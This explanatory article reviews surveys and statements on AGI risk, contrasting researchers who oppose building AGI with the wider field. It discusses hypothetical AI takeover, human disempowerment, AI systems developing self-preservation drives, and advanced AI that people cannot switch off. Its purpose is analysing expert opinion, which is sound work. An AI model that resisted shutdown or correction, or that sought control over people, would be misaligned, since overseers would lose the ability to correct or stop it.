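# Expected outcomes of AGI among researchers who oppose building it

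## What counts as AGI, a bad outcome and opposition to building

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Several of the largest AI companies want to build it. Some AI researchers think nobody should build it, either ever or until someone can show that it is safe. Some of these researchers expect AGI to kill everyone. Others expect that people will survive but lose control of their future, that a few people will gain far too much power, or that AGI will cause a great deal of ordinary social damage. Many of their colleagues expect large benefits, harms that institutions can manage, and a small chance of catastrophe.

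People on all sides of this argument often use the same words to mean different things. A forecast of "doom from AGI" depends on what the speaker means by "AGI" and "doom", and on the time frame. Whether the speaker wants anyone to build AGI is a separate question.

### AGI and superintelligence

Definitions of AGI differ over how capable the machine must be and which work counts. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and proposes testing for it with the test batteries psychologists use on people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses the term for AI that does the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including projects that take months. OpenAI's 2018 definition requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025),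 in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object that this definition reduces scientific and social questions to money. According to *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, which would make "as general as a human" a poor target.

Two surveys of researchers' views on risk gave respondents further definitions of AGI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and defined AGI as AI systems "better at STEM research than the best human scientists", whatever else they can do. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, which covers 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in February 2026, defined it as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the job roles in the 2025 economy. A job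 counts as automatable if machines could do it better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not any employer adopts them.

Field's definition and the summit's test can classify the same system differently. A system that out-thinks the best chemists and physicists but has no body is AGI by Field's definition. It fails the summit's test if, as one respondent there argued, more than a tenth of jobs are manual or need something like a human body, such as those of construction workers, barbers and restaurant servers. Cheap, competent robots and office software that could take over 95% of jobs but had never produced an original scientific idea would pass the summit's test and fail Field's.

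Forecasts depend on how the question is worded. The median respondent at the summit gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, and several said they chose later dates because the question included physical jobs. One would have given a date one to three years earlier if it had covered only computer work.

A survey of 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 produced a far bigger gap. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and about the full automation of labour, meaning every occupation. *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance* reports even odds of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116, which is 69 years later. The two dates ought to be close, because occupations are made up of tasks, and a machine that can do every task should be able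 to do every occupation.

The summit's 2033 and that 2116 came from different people, more than two years apart, and most of the summit's guests had built careers on the idea that AGI matters soon. The eighty-year difference therefore can't be attributed to softening "every" to "90%" alone. The gap within the 2023 survey is better evidence of how much the definition matters, since both answers came from one pool of researchers at one time.

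The wording probably affects forecasts of risk too, though neither Field nor the summit's organisers tested this. A machine that does better research than any scientist could also do AI research, and so could start recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which in turn design better ones. Respondents with that machine in mind are picturing something quite close to superintelligence, unlike those who picture automated offices and warehouses. The wording also matters when interpreting doubts about feasibility. Only 27% of Field's respondents agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, but they were judging whether such methods could beat the best scientists, so their answers don't show what they expected of AI in ordinary jobs.

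Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit launched in October 2025, describes AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's announcement of that statement, says "most", which is a much weaker standard. Some people deny that anyone is close to meeting either definition. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, holds that nobody knows how to create such machines or whether they are possible, and calls the appeal to recursive self-improvement "a rhetorical crutch".

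### A ladder of outcomes

Between extinction and something like utopia lie several outcomes that forecasters tend to lump together. Roughly from worst to best, they are:

| Outcome | What happens to people | Who controls the future |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Everyone dies | AI systems, or nobody |
| AI takeover with survivors | AI systems seize control, and some or all people live on | AI systems |
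| Disempowerment | People live on but lose their say for good, perhaps without any seizure of power | AI systems, or no one in particular |
| Entrenched authoritarian rule | A small group uses AI to hold power indefinitely | That group |
| Severe but recoverable harm | Many deaths or great damage, for instance from an AI-assisted attack | People, once they have rebuilt |
| Mixed results | Some gain, while others lose work, privacy or trust in what they read | People |
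| Great benefit | Much better health and far more wealth | People |

The order is open to dispute. One could reasonably prefer a takeover by AI systems that treat people well to a permanent human tyranny.

An AI takeover would not necessarily kill everyone, or even most people. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in a comment on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, guesses that if AI took over, about half of the people now living would die, in expectation, and the chance of human extinction within 300 years would be around 25%. On those numbers, treating a takeover forecast as an extinction forecast overstates the risk of extinction fourfold.

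Fears of extinction or takeover by AI are mostly fears about alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend or value. They rest on a claim called instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as survival and resources. Entrenched authoritarian rule doesn't require an alignment failure, because a dictator could use an AI that obeyed its owners perfectly. Of the 59 respondents from the summit, 43 wanted people who work on existential risk to put more resources into the danger of humans using AI to take over.

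Less severe outcomes can still involve large harms. One of Field's respondents thought the top misconception about catastrophic AI risk was that it comes from rogue machines. This person worried about damage that accumulates slowly as fake news erodes a common view of the world, automation widens inequality and autonomous weapons make armed confrontation more frequent. The result could be "mixed results" or something much worse, depending on whether societies can repair the damage.

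Researchers use "existential catastrophe" for human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. This excludes recoverable harm, but it is less clear which kinds of disempowerment count. The summit's organisers asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", and respondents interpreted disempowerment differently, so the 59 percentages they gave are not estimates of a single event. One did not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no present-day humans were around. Another put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but thought disempowerment might not make the future bad. A third excluded the case in which people deliberately hand over to a successor species that keeps many of their values.

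### What P(doom) measures

P(doom) is a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. It uses the standard notation P(x), the probability of x, with "doom" as a joking word for the catastrophe. The term developed among the rationalists, an online community around the forum LessWrong, where the programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used it first, in a 2009 comment. Newspapers picked it up in 2023, after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, when well-known scientists began to warn about AI in public.

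A P(doom) given without its definition and assumptions omits most of what a listener needs to interpret it. Some speakers use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The period varies from ten years to a century or more. Some people also give the probability assuming that AGI or superintelligence arrives, while others include the chance that it never does. When the podcaster Lex Fridman asked the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy how likely superintelligent AI was to destroy human civilisation, Yampolskiy asked, "What's the timeframe?", and they settled on a hundred years, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*.

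Suppose that Ana and Ben both say "20%". Ana means that AI will drive humanity extinct by 2100, all things considered. Ben means that AI systems will take over if AGI is built this century. He thinks there is an even chance that it will be, and that a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction. Leaving other routes aside, his probability of extinction is

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.025,

or 2.5%, an eighth of Ana's. They could argue for an hour about alignment without noticing.

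*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that the definition of doom varies between sources, but just before the warning it mislabels a survey result. It reports that AI researchers in 2023 gave a mean "extinction risk" of 14.4% within 100 years, though the survey question also covered permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes in full a version of the question with no time limit, which combined the same two outcomes and drew a mean of 16.2%. Neither figure shows how much of the concern was about extinction alone.

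P(doom) estimates also don't come from a model that someone could check. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, has given a figure of 10 to 20%, but Axios quotes him as saying, "Anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess." A P(doom) is much more useful as a report of how worried somebody is than as a measurement of the risk.

### Four kinds of opposition

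Yampolskiy opposes ever building general superintelligence. When an interviewer on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) asked what should happen if the whole world agreed with him, he replied, "We would not build general superintelligence." In his view, people would get the economic and scientific benefits from narrow systems, each made for a particular problem such as a specific disease. He rejects waiting for better safety methods because he thinks none can suffice. In the Fridman interview he compared the control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that developers may do a good job with the next few models, but that the systems keep learning, eventually modify themselves and encounter malicious people, and that developers don't get a second chance.

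The signers of the *Statement on Superintelligence* oppose building superintelligence until it is shown to be safe. One of them, the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, says in Hardin's announcement that "to safely advance toward superintelligence", scientists must first work out how to design AI systems that are fundamentally incapable of harming people, and the public must get a stronger say. He objects to building superintelligence before these conditions are met, and in principle they could be.

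A narrower objection concerns autonomy. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that the risks to people rise with the amount of control a user hands over. It opposes systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints, and finds a better balance of risk and benefit in semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control. This objection depends little on generality, so it could apply to an agent well short of AGI and might not apply to a very capable system that only answered questions.

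Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to stop treating AGI as the goal of their field. They decline to define the term because they object to people using it as if everyone agreed on its meaning. They call this the "illusion of consensus", one of six "traps" that they say talk of AGI makes worse. Another is the "goal lottery", in which money or luck makes a goal popular without much scientific or social merit. They recommend pursuing many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people. They do not propose a ban, and their argument does not rest on the risk of extinction.

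The phrase "opponent of building" properly fits only people who say that nobody should ever build AGI or superintelligence, or that building it should be prohibited until stated conditions are met. This includes Yampolskiy and the signers of the 2025 statement, but not researchers who dislike autonomous agents or think AGI is a muddled goal. Surveys can blur this distinction. Field offered four answers on when to build AGI: never, eventually, soon but not at full speed, and at full speed. The only obvious answer for someone with Bengio's view is "eventually", which would group them with people who would object to any ban.

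### The statements of 2023 and 2025

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, is a single sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no probability, policy or view on whether anyone should build AGI. The headline of the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", a claim about size that the signed text does not make. The signers included Hinton and Bengio, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies were racing to build AGI.

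The statement of 22 October 2025 is much more demanding. Its signers want governments to forbid anyone to develop superintelligence until two conditions are met. Scientists must reach a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and there must be "strong public buy-in". Hinton and Bengio signed this statement too. The institute's announcement does not name Altman, Hassabis or Amodei among the signers. The number of signers later passed 71,000, most of them members of the public.

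Signers disagree about whether the statement calls for a ban. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says in the announcement that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signer, writing in Asia Times, calls it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". The text supports the global ban reading for now and Russell's reading at some later date. That date is unclear because the text doesn't specify who would judge whether its two conditions are met and sets no threshold for "broad" or "strong". If control is impossible, as Yampolskiy thinks, the prohibition would never end.

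The statement also does not cover AGI that falls short of superintelligence. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep The Future Human*, would "close the gates" on both AGI and superintelligence. He is the executive director of the institute that organised the statement, so the statement is milder than the view of at least one person behind it.

### Why a forecast does not settle the matter

Some opposition to building AGI rests on a forecast of disaster. *The Problem* (2024), which presents the view of research scientists at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, "the result will be an unprecedented catastrophe". Their opposition to building it follows almost directly from that forecast.

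Other opponents don't rely on such a forecast. The preamble to the 2025 statement lists economic obsolescence and disempowerment first, then lost freedoms, civil liberties and dignity, and ends with "even potential human extinction". A person could sign because of the earlier concerns and think extinction far-fetched. Newport doesn't even think the companies can build superintelligence, but he thinks the attempt does harm anyway. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at only 2% may also oppose building AGI, on the grounds that no company is entitled to run that risk with other people's lives.

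A researcher can also see a substantial risk of catastrophe and still work for a company that builds advanced AI. In September 2026 a safety researcher at Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable AI in the world, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. A colleague who was leaving the company said that AI firms were "gambling with our lives". Whether someone opposes building AGI also depends on other beliefs, such as how much good it would do and whether somebody less careful would build it anyway, and people with the same P(doom) can differ on these.

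Even so, people who fear AGI are more likely to oppose building it. Among Field's respondents, answers to "when should we build AGI?" correlated strongly with how seriously they took the risk.

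## What surveys show about researchers who say AGI should never be built

Most surveys of AI researchers ask for predictions, such as when a machine will pass some threshold or how likely a catastrophe is. Field also asked his 111 respondents about their preferences, including when people should build AGI, and one of the four answers was "We should never build AGI". His survey is probably the most direct evidence of what researchers who hold that view believe. The evidence is thin, though, because Field reports no question about how likely any outcome is, and the group that chose "never" may be tiny.

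### Who answered

Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Most of those he emailed had published at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. He added about 100 doctoral students in machine learning, roughly 20 LinkedIn connections, and safety researchers from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship. The fellowship, which also funded the study, supplied most of the safety researchers in the sample, so the people who knew the arguments about AI risk best were recruited differently from everyone else.

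Some respondents quit partway, and Field reports that 87 reached the final third of the survey. He breaks respondents down by career as 66.3% academics, 16.3% in industry, 9.3% safety researchers and 8.1% others. These percentages can't be based on all 111 respondents, because no whole number out of 111 comes to 66.3%. They fit a total of 86: 57 academics, 14 people in industry, 8 safety researchers and 7 others. In Field's table of average ratings, every figure for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, so that table probably includes only seven of them. His comparisons between professions are therefore based on seven or eight safety researchers.

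Field's survey had a response rate of 10%, and he suspects that experts with an interest in AI safety were more likely to reply. Sceptics do turn down such surveys. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts invited to its 2023 survey. He read the questions and declined because many of them took what he called an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many sceptics declined Field's survey for the same reason, his sample is more worried than the profession as a whole.

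Selection could also work in the opposite direction for people who would never build AGI. Someone who thinks building it is wrong has a reason to leave machine learning or never enter it, and people who leave early don't appear on a list of NeurIPS authors.

### What Field asked

Respondents first rated how well they knew eight technical terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety. They then rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), read a short passage that Field's software picked at random from four, and rated the statements again.

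Field based the nine statements on interviews that another researcher, Vael Gates, had conducted with around 100 AI experts about the standard arguments for existential risk. He transcribed 42 of these interviews, used the language model Claude to extract the main objections and counterarguments, and turned the top nine into statements that people could accept or reject. He sorted them using a taxonomy of objections by Yampolskiy, who opposes general superintelligence. This design suits Field's purpose, which was largely to find out why some experts aren't worried, but it is much less suited to finding out what worried experts expect.

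The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed or strongly agreed before the reading, followed by the average rating in each profession.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or later, may have welfare that matters morally | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
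| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
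| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Few of these experts are hostile to safety research. Asked whether safety work wastes time, the 14 people in industry disagreed slightly more firmly than the seven safety researchers, but the groups are too small for the difference to mean much.

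While 77% of respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% thought those risks were generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% of them (77 + 43 − 100) agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a risk can deserve serious attention and still be smaller than people often claim.

### The people who chose "never"

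Field's bar chart breaks down answers on when to build AGI by profession, but his text doesn't state how many people chose "never". At least four must have, because he reports that this group's ratings of one statement averaged 1.8, and fewer than four whole-number ratings can't produce that average. He also writes that safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon". The sample included about eight safety researchers, so at most three of them can have chosen "never".

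Most of the people in the sample who work on the risks of advanced AI did not want to rule out building it. At least one of the respondents who said AGI should never be built, and quite possibly nearly all of them, came from academia, industry or the "other" group. Industry respondents were also divided. Field writes that "36" industry professionals preferred rapid development, but this must be a percentage, since only about 14 people from industry gave their profession, and five of 14 is 36%.

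Field's clearest finding about the "never" group is that it disagreed quite firmly with the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". The group averaged 1.8, on a scale where 2 means "disagree" and 3 is neutral. Those who want AGI soon averaged 3.4, which is only slightly towards agreement, so Field's phrase for them, "tend to agree", slightly overstates this.

The gap of 1.6 points is large, given that ratings of this statement across the whole sample had a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary) of 1.32. If only four or five people chose "never", chance could easily have moved their average by half a point or more, but a sizeable gap would probably remain even then. Field says that other technical beliefs showed a similar pattern.

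Doubt that anyone could switch AGI off does not by itself explain why these researchers would refuse to build it. The safety researchers doubted this even more, yet most of them would build AGI eventually. Their average response to the statement about switching it off was 1.29, which means that at least five of the seven strongly disagreed.

The two groups may differ in whether they think the problem of control has a solution. A safety researcher can believe that today's developers couldn't reliably shut down a very advanced system but that later developers could. Yampolskiy believes that no method will ever suffice, so he concludes that AGI should never be built. Field reports no question on whether anyone could eventually make AGI safe, though the answers would probably best explain the choice between "eventually" and "never".

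The answers also depend on Field's demanding definition of AGI. Someone who would never build a machine that outperforms the best scientists might not object to software that automates most office work.

### Tools and agents

Field concludes that AI experts hold one of two worldviews. Those who hold the first, "AI as controllable tool", expect future AI to resemble other software, with no goals of its own, and believe people will be able to turn it off. They think talk of catastrophe is overblown, and they tend to want AGI sooner and to know fewer AI safety terms. Those who hold the second, "AI as uncontrollable agent", see advanced AI as more like a new species that will develop drives to preserve itself and gain control. They think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Safety researchers are more likely to hold this second view.

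According to Field, the group that chose "never" belongs at the "agent" end. This suggests that its members picture AGI as something that acts for itself and may resist correction.

Field derived the two worldviews from correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. He drew a network in which a line joins two beliefs if their correlation is at least 0.25 and statistically significant. A correlation of 0.25 is modest, since the answers to one question then account for about 6% of the variation in answers to the other. He included only the five statements with the strongest correlations, plus the question on when to build AGI, so the network was bound to show beliefs that go together.

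The averages for professionals don't fit well with a division into two camps. People in industry leaned towards agreeing both that future AIs will be tools without their own goals (3.50) and that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs (3.36). Academics leaned the same way, though less strongly (3.09 and 3.35). The two statements seem to contradict each other, so either some people were thinking of different systems when they answered, or many have no settled view. A spectrum of views with many people near the middle would explain these averages at least as well as two distinct worldviews.

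The distinction still has some merit. Field connects it with the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's contrast between "engineering" and "philosophy" approaches to AI safety. Engineers start from problems in existing systems and ask which will get worse. People who take the philosophical approach start from the limit of very advanced systems and will consider thought experiments that make no sense for today's models. Two researchers could therefore agree about every existing AI system but disagree about AGI, because one extrapolates from current systems and the other reasons back from the limit. One of Field's respondents complained that people assume warnings of catastrophe are only about large language models.

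### Why "never" is not a forecast

The title of Field's paper contains "P(doom)", but he does not report asking respondents to estimate it. The two figures he cites, 99% for Yampolskiy and effectively zero for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, come from their posts on X. Any claim about what his "never" group expects from AGI is therefore an inference from what its members believe about control.

Disagreeing with the statement about the off switch doesn't establish that a respondent expects disaster. The statement includes the word "always", so anyone who can imagine a single exception should disagree with it, even if they think shutdown would work 999 times in 1,000. A forecast of disaster also depends on how often AI systems would behave badly, how much damage a system that nobody could turn off would do, and whether people could recover. Field's respondents could have given almost any answer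 to those questions.

The statement about overstated risks comes closer to a forecast, but respondents have to decide for themselves whose account of the risks it refers to. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% might agree with it after reading Yampolskiy and disagree after reading LeCun.

Two people could both choose "never" and rate all nine statements identically while expecting different outcomes, and Field's data would not show the difference. One might be 80% confident that AGI will kill everyone, while the other might put the chance of catastrophe at 3% and consider even that too much to impose on others. A third person might expect AGI to obey its owners and object because of who the owners are. In answer to an open question about misconceptions, one respondent wrote that the most pressing current risk was not evil AI but "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".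 Field does not link these written answers to the choice of when to build, so the paper does not show whether that respondent would ever build AGI.

Some people would refuse to build a machine that could feel, regardless of its intelligence. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. Of those asked, 17% agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience, and 59% disagreed. A researcher with that objection might well choose "never" in Field's survey too, if they expected AGI to have experiences. More than half of Field's respondents accepted that some AIs might have welfare that matters, and he found that this belief was only very weakly related to their other answers, including those about danger.

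At most, we can conclude that members of the "never" group are more pessimistic than their colleagues about controlling AI. Their average P(doom) is probably higher too, but we can't tell from Field's survey how much higher, or whether they have extinction or something less severe in mind.

### Does scepticism come from not knowing the arguments?

Field suggests that many experts may doubt the risks more because they are unfamiliar with alignment research than because they disagree with its premises. If he is right, some of them would move towards the view of those who oppose building AGI after reading a little of that research.

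Many respondents lacked the vocabulary. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had "only heard of" it. The share was 58% for scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people), 63% for instrumental convergence, and 77% for coherent extrapolated volition (a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed). The last is a specialist term from 2004, and plenty of people could follow the debate about AGI without knowing it.

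Field exaggerates the gap in his abstract, where he writes that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence. In the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew the idea at least fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, so the remaining 16% must have known a little. The share who had heard of it is therefore 37% plus everyone in the 63% who ticked "heard of it". He makes the same mistake with coherent extrapolated volition, giving 8% where the true figure is at least 23%.

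People can also consider an idea without knowing the term for it. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, advanced AI systems will try to preserve themselves, and 51% of respondents agreed that such drives will emerge. Since 63% barely knew the term, at least 14% of the sample must have accepted something very like the thesis while barely knowing its name.

The statistical link between familiarity and worry is weak, although Field calls it strong in his conclusion. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Among people who knew instrumental convergence well, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. But only about 23 people knew the term that well, so the difference comes to about three people.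 Field's other comparison is better supported. Of those who knew scalable oversight well, 15% believed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. That 15% is roughly four people, instead of the expected ten.

A handful of safety researchers could account for much of the pattern. Suppose that all seven knew instrumental convergence well, and that for everybody else familiarity made no difference to opinion. The seven rated "catastrophic risks are overstated" at 1.57 on average, while the academics and industry people together averaged about 3.3. The 23 people who knew the term would then average

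(7 × 1.57 + 16 × 3.3) / 23 ≈ 2.8,

against 3.3 for the people who didn't. With a standard deviation of 1.19, that gap corresponds to a correlation of about −0.18, which is most of the −0.23 that Field found. Seven people, most of whom he recruited through a fellowship on AI safety, could thus produce nearly the whole effect by themselves.

Even a strong correlation would not establish the direction of cause. People who already fear AI have a reason to read about alignment, and some of them apply for fellowships in it, while those who think AGI is a fantasy have little reason to learn its safety vocabulary. Field's most worried respondents also knew slightly less about machine learning than the others did. One could conclude, by the reasoning he applies to sceptics, that they fear AGI because they don't understand how the systems work. Field instead explains that they are concerned with future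 systems, and sceptics are entitled to a similarly charitable explanation.

### The readings

Only the survey's randomly assigned readings could show cause and effect. If experts are calm because they don't know the arguments, reading one should worry them.

Three of the four passages were warnings. One, from *Myths and Moonshine* by the leading AI researcher Stuart Russell, sets out the alignment problem. Another came from Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is largely about other technologies. The third, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, is a vivid scenario of the near future. For comparison, some respondents read the fourth passage, a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor existential risk.

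After reading, respondents were slightly less inclined to say that catastrophic risks are overstated and slightly more inclined to say that researchers should be concerned, but the changes were too small for Field to rule out chance. He also found no significant difference between the passages' effects, though readers thought Russell's was the most convincing.

These results are some evidence against the idea that unfamiliarity is the main problem. Field takes them as a sign of robust worldviews that resist persuasion, which is hard to reconcile with his suggestion that sceptics mostly lack information. Several people who left written comments had followed the argument and thought it was bad. One objected to extrapolating from orders-of-magnitude improvements, comparing this to predicting human-level intelligence from the number of transistors on a chip. Another saw "no evidence, just the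 usual dramatic narrativization of events".

The experiment spread 87 people over four passages, or about 22 readers each, so Field could reliably have detected only a fairly large shift in opinion. The reading took less than five minutes, and Field measured opinion straight afterwards. A book, or a year of working with AI systems that misbehave, might change opinions that a short excerpt could not. Other researchers have tested longer attempts at persuasion.

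### Slowing and stopping

Field's survey is a little old given how fast AI research moves, and he warns that results from even a few years earlier may no longer hold. More recent evidence points to growing unease. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured "slowing or stopping" the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems.

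That majority combines two very different demands, slowing down and stopping. If 55 researchers out of 100 favour one or the other, 50 might want to slow down and five to stop, or 15 to slow down and 40 to stop, and the headline figure would be the same. Even those who would stop might want only a temporary halt. The November figure is therefore good evidence that dissatisfaction with the pace is common, but it is nearly useless for counting researchers who think AGI should never be built.

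When pollsters ask about slowing and stopping AI separately, the difference can be large. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Researchers may differ from the public on this. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 41% of the American public agreed that developers should never build AI with subjective experience, more than twice the share among AI researchers. If researchers are equally reluctant to forbid other kinds of AI, most of the November majority probably wants to slow development rather than stop it, though this is a guess based on a rather different question.

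An earlier survey of AI researchers is even more open to interpretation. Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% said it should. Three of Field's four answers are compatible with rejecting maximum speed. The four in ten could include both people who want AGI soon but with a bit more care and people who never want it. Respondents who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to favour fast development, which makes sense because they would see little chance of preventing it.

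Employees of frontier AI companies have also asked for a way to slow down. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines. They warned of "a real risk" that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that research.

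Like Field's "agent" camp, the signers take loss of control seriously and think it could come quickly. But they ask for the ability to slow down if necessary, and they introduce that request by saying that AI could help create "a dramatically better future". Most of them could comfortably have chosen "eventually" or "soon" in Field's survey.

How a survey raises the subject matters as much as the answers it offers. A University College London team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries the open question "What worries you most about AI?", apparently in the same survey that Tech Brew covered. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% named existential risk. Field found that 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

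The two results are compatible. When asked for their greatest worry, people tend to name something likely or already under way, and a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may reasonably be more worried about disinformation. The 3% is therefore a poor estimate of how many researchers think AI could end humanity. The 77% is also a poor estimate of how many expect it to, because researchers can easily agree that others should be concerned about a risk, even if other things worry them more. Finding out what researchers expect requires asking them for probabilities.

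## What AI researchers in general expect

Since 2016, AI Impacts has run a series of surveys, led by Katja Grace, asking researchers how likely advanced AI is to turn out well or badly. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had published at leading AI venues, and it provides a baseline for comparison with researchers who oppose building AGI. The typical respondent thought very capable AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, but gave about a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, compared with Yampolskiy's 99%.

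### Five outcomes

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an October 2023 survey alongside those of a smaller round from 2022. For the 2023 survey, the team wrote to all the researchers they could find contact details for who had published in the previous year at any of five conferences, including NeurIPS, or in one journal. They contacted about 20,000 people and offered $50 for taking part, and 15% responded.

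Almost every respondent answered the same central question. They had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, and then divide 100% among five descriptions of its long-run impact on humanity:

- extremely good, such as a rapid rise in human flourishing
- on balance good
- roughly neutral
- on balance bad
- extremely bad, such as human extinction

The median respondent gave 10% to "extremely good" and 5% to "extremely bad". The mean for "extremely bad" was higher, at 9%, because a minority gave large numbers. Respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist, so these figures don't reflect whether or when they expected it to be built.

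### Worried optimists

On this question most researchers come out as optimists. Good outcomes seemed likelier than bad ones to 68% of respondents. But 48% of these net optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the net pessimists gave at least 5% to an extremely good one. As a share of everyone who answered, the worried optimists come to

0.68 × 0.48 ≈ 0.33,

or about a third.

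Altogether, 58% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. More than half of them, or 33% of all respondents, still thought HLMI was more likely to turn out well than badly. They are neither doomers nor enthusiasts, the two groups into which people tend to be sorted in public argument about AI.

The label "net optimist" depends only on whether a researcher thinks good outcomes are more likely than bad ones, not on how good or bad those outcomes would be. Someone who gave 60% to "on balance good" and 40% to "extremely bad" would count as a net optimist, and might also think that building HLMI would be insane. The 68% figure therefore doesn't measure how many researchers think the gamble is worth taking.

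Other surveys have found a similar mixture. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, cited by O'Donovan, the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits. Only 21% were simply positive. In a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors, cited by Grace and colleagues, 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where AI will end up and 17% were pessimistic.

### What researchers make of the opponents' premises

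AI Impacts also asked researchers about several claims that arguments for catastrophe rely on. The researchers accepted some of these claims more readily than one might expect, given that their median estimate of the chance of disaster is 5%.

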